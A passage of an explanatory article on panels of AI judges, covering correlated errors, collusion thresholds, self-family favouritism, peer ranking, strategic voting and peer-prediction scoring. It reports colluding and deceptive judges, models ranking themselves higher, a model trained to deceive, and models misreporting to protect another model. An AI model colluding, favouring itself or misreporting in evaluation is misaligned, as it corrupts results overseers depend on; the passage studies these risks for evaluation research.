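|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | Almost 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
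| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges missed the most common human label on 51 items, but on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer to those items. However, ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. Kohli's adjustment for how much people disagreed accounted for only 7% of the MNLI gap, and the correlation was even higher on RewardBench, at 0.44.

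Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem either, since the three most correlated pairs on MNLI each combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

### Newer and stronger judges

Most of Kohli's judges are now well behind the best models, but Hossain and colleagues tested newer judges, whose errors overlap even more. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Ten weaker judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes.

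The weaker panel's majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong, against 93% for the three strong models. Adding five small judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the enlarged panel was slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The effective number of votes measures only how much the judges' errors overlap, so a developer also needs to know how often each judge is wrong.

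Dependence between judges' votes matters most when someone calculates the uncertainty in a result. If ten judges compare 100 pairs of answers, they produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair are not independent. On one part of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in 79% of their samples when they treated every vote as an independent observation, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

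Asking the same model several times helps even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes instead of one from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

### How many colluding judges a majority can bear

Suppose that a share *c* of a large panel always votes for the worse of two answers, and that each honest judge is independently right with probability *p*. The correct answer then gets about (1 − *c*)*p* of the votes. It wins if this is more than one half, which means that

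*c* < 1 − 1/(2*p*).

If honest judges are right 68% of the time, roughly the average in Kohli's MNLI test, the panel can tolerate just over 26% colluders. The limit rises to 44% if honest judges are right 90% of the time, and reaches one half only if they are never wrong. If they are right 60% of the time, the limit is 17%, which is why 20 hostile raters out of 101 (about 20%) did so much damage in the earlier jury example.

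The limit applies to very large panels. A small panel loses accuracy well before reaching it, as this table for nine judges shows, again with *p* at 68%.

| Colluding judges | Majority right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 38% |

When judges share errors, a large panel is no longer almost certain to be right whenever the share of colluders is below the limit, because the share of honest judges who are right varies from one comparison to the next. If a shared blind spot leaves only 55% of honest judges right on some comparison, colluders need just over 9% of the panel to reverse the verdict. If fewer than half of the honest judges are right, the panel is wrong even without collusion.

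*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* models this by drawing the share *q* of judges who are right on each comparison from a beta distribution, with parameters

α = *ps* and β = (1 − *p*)*s*, where *s* = 1/ρ − 1.

With *p* at 0.68 and ρ at 0.391, even an unlimited panel of honest judges is right only 72% of the time, because *q* is above 50% in only 72% of comparisons. If a fifth of the panel colludes, *q* among the honest judges must be above 62.5% for the majority to be right, which is true in 63% of comparisons. If the judges' errors were independent, the same large panel would almost always be right.

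Kohli's vote counts allow a rough estimate of how much hostile judges would lower accuracy on real data. About 54 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a correct 5–4 verdict, and a judge picked at random would have been in the majority on about 30 of them. Turning that judge hostile would therefore have lowered the panel's accuracy by about three percentage points. Two hostile judges would have lowered it by about eight, mainly by reversing 5–4 and 6–3 verdicts.

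A panel can be vulnerable to collusion even when the average correlation between its judges' votes is low. Hossain and colleagues relabelled some of their data so that a group of judges with the same bias would be wrong together. As they relabelled more, the correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the apparent number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but verdicts with at least three-quarters support became less reliable. Favouring verdicts with support from outside the biased group helped here, but did slight harm when no such group existed. No method they tested consistently beat a plain majority.

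### Favouritism towards a judge's own family

Judges may also share a preference for particular models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model families Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each family judged answers from every pair of families, shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. When a judge saw answers from its own family, they came from a different model.

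Awuni and colleagues tested whether AI judges favour their own model family by comparing the support that each family's answers received from its own judge and from the other three judges. All four families showed favouritism, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Checking only whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to the others can't separate favouritism from quality, since those answers may be better. By that measure, Qwen seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all.

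Adjusting for human verdicts, which were available for some of the comparisons, did not reduce the effect. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, and adjusting for this cut the estimated effect by 61%.

A difference of a few points can decide a ranking. The average effect was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known automatic ranking. Replacing a panel that balanced the families with one of a different make-up changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes.

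However, these judges were unreliable. They reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues had to count those cases as ties. A stronger judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reversed only 15%. Stronger models might also show a different amount of favouritism.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends taking a majority vote that excludes any judge related to the model under evaluation. This removes the direct conflict of interest, but it makes the panel smaller and doesn't remove preferences that unrelated judges share. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that panels of safety judges were less easily swayed by superficial features than single judges were, but even the best panel remained sensitive to apologies and to the order of the answers.

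### Models that rank one another

Some developers have the competing models rank one another instead of using separate judges. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4o and Claude models answer the same questions. Each model then ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. The researchers combined these rankings under several rules and compared the results with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena.

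Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots. On individual questions from a general test, its rankings had the highest average correlation with the human ranking, at 0.37, compared with 0.34 for Copeland, 0.31 for the best single judge and 0.30 for the Borda count. These figures are low partly because Arena ranks models on overall performance, and the best model overall doesn't give the best answer to every question. Averaging the Kemeny rankings over a whole dataset worked much better. On a set of school mathematics problems, the averaged ranking agreed with the human ranking on 14 of the 15 pairs of models.

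Instant-runoff did surprisingly badly, with an average correlation of −0.15. With six ballots and six answers, some answers will often have no first-place votes, so ties decide much of the order of elimination. Ties could explain a correlation near zero, but a negative one suggests a problem with how the researchers broke them or applied the rule. The result is weak evidence against instant-runoff, which is normally used to choose a winner rather than produce a full ranking.

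Most of the models ranked themselves higher than their peers ranked them, in a few cases by about one place. Under Kemeny's rule, including these self-rankings moved a model's average position by at most about a third of a place on the three datasets that Gao and colleagues report in detail. One biased ballot in six can change a head-to-head result only when the other five are closely divided.

Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of one model rank the possible answers to multiple-choice questions, then replaced some of the ballots with random ones. Most rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten ballots were random, though colluding ballots would do more damage. Plurality tolerated random ballots as well as more complicated rules did.

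### Do language models vote strategically?

A model trying to win a peer ranking would have an incentive to bury its strongest rival. Gao and colleagues did not test for this, and there is hardly any direct evidence about it.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a suitable test of whether language models vote strategically. A model receives a true ranking of three to five options, the ballots of four other voters, and one of five voting rules. Software tries every ballot the model could cast to determine whether any lie would help. A lie helps in 300 of the 600 elections. The researchers have published scores only for simple benchmarks, not for language models. One benchmark, a voter who picks a ballot at random, finds a helpful lie in 22% of the elections that have one. The researchers say they found no peer-reviewed study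 that measures the same thing.

Wesley Holliday, Alexander Kristoffersen and Eric Pacuit ran an experiment on more than 100,000 small neural networks, which are not language models. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily from limited information but had difficulty manipulating instant-runoff voting, much as people did in the laboratory. *LLM Voting* (2024) compared language models with people voting on how to spend a public budget. Giving the models personas made them more self-interested than people, but a self-interested ballot can still be sincere.

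Models have misreported in other settings to protect another model, according to *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*.

### Peer prediction

*Peer prediction* is meant to give judges a reason to be honest when nobody can check their answers. It rewards each judge whose report helps predict the other judges' reports, on the theory that honest answers contain information about the truth and therefore about one another. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) used this approach with one model answering questions and several others judging the answers.

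Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a separate model, the *expert*, to do the predicting. The expert estimates the probability of participant *t*'s answer twice, without and with participant *s*'s answer in view. Participant *s* then earns

log P(answer of *t*, given answer of *s*) − log P(answer of *t*).

If seeing *s*'s answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 40%, *s* earns log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, *s* loses the same amount. The total score is the sum of these amounts over all participants and experts.

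If all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to one another, honesty by everyone is a Nash equilibrium, so no one can gain by being the only liar. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues also show that when beliefs differ, honesty is nearly optimal if there are enough participants and experts. With four possible answers and fairly similar beliefs, their proof can require about 700 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that a liar gains at most 0.1, whereas their experiments used only a handful.

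The results were nevertheless promising. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. It also worked better than a conventional AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

Peer prediction also distinguished honest from deceptive answers better than a conventional judge did when the participants were much larger than the model assessing them (the expert). Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the other participants' answers, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and lowers the liar's score more. The advantage disappeared with larger experts. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 for an expert with 0.5 billion parameters, −0.16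 for an expert with 7 billion, and 0.24 for a conventional judge with 7 billion.

Collusion can defeat the method. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest participants scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, the honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues have no theorem that covers collusion.

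Peer prediction also can't correct mistakes that honest judges share. If most of a panel believes the same wrong answer, an honest report of that belief helps predict the other judges' reports and earns a good score. The method can therefore discourage lying without making the judges' errors more independent.
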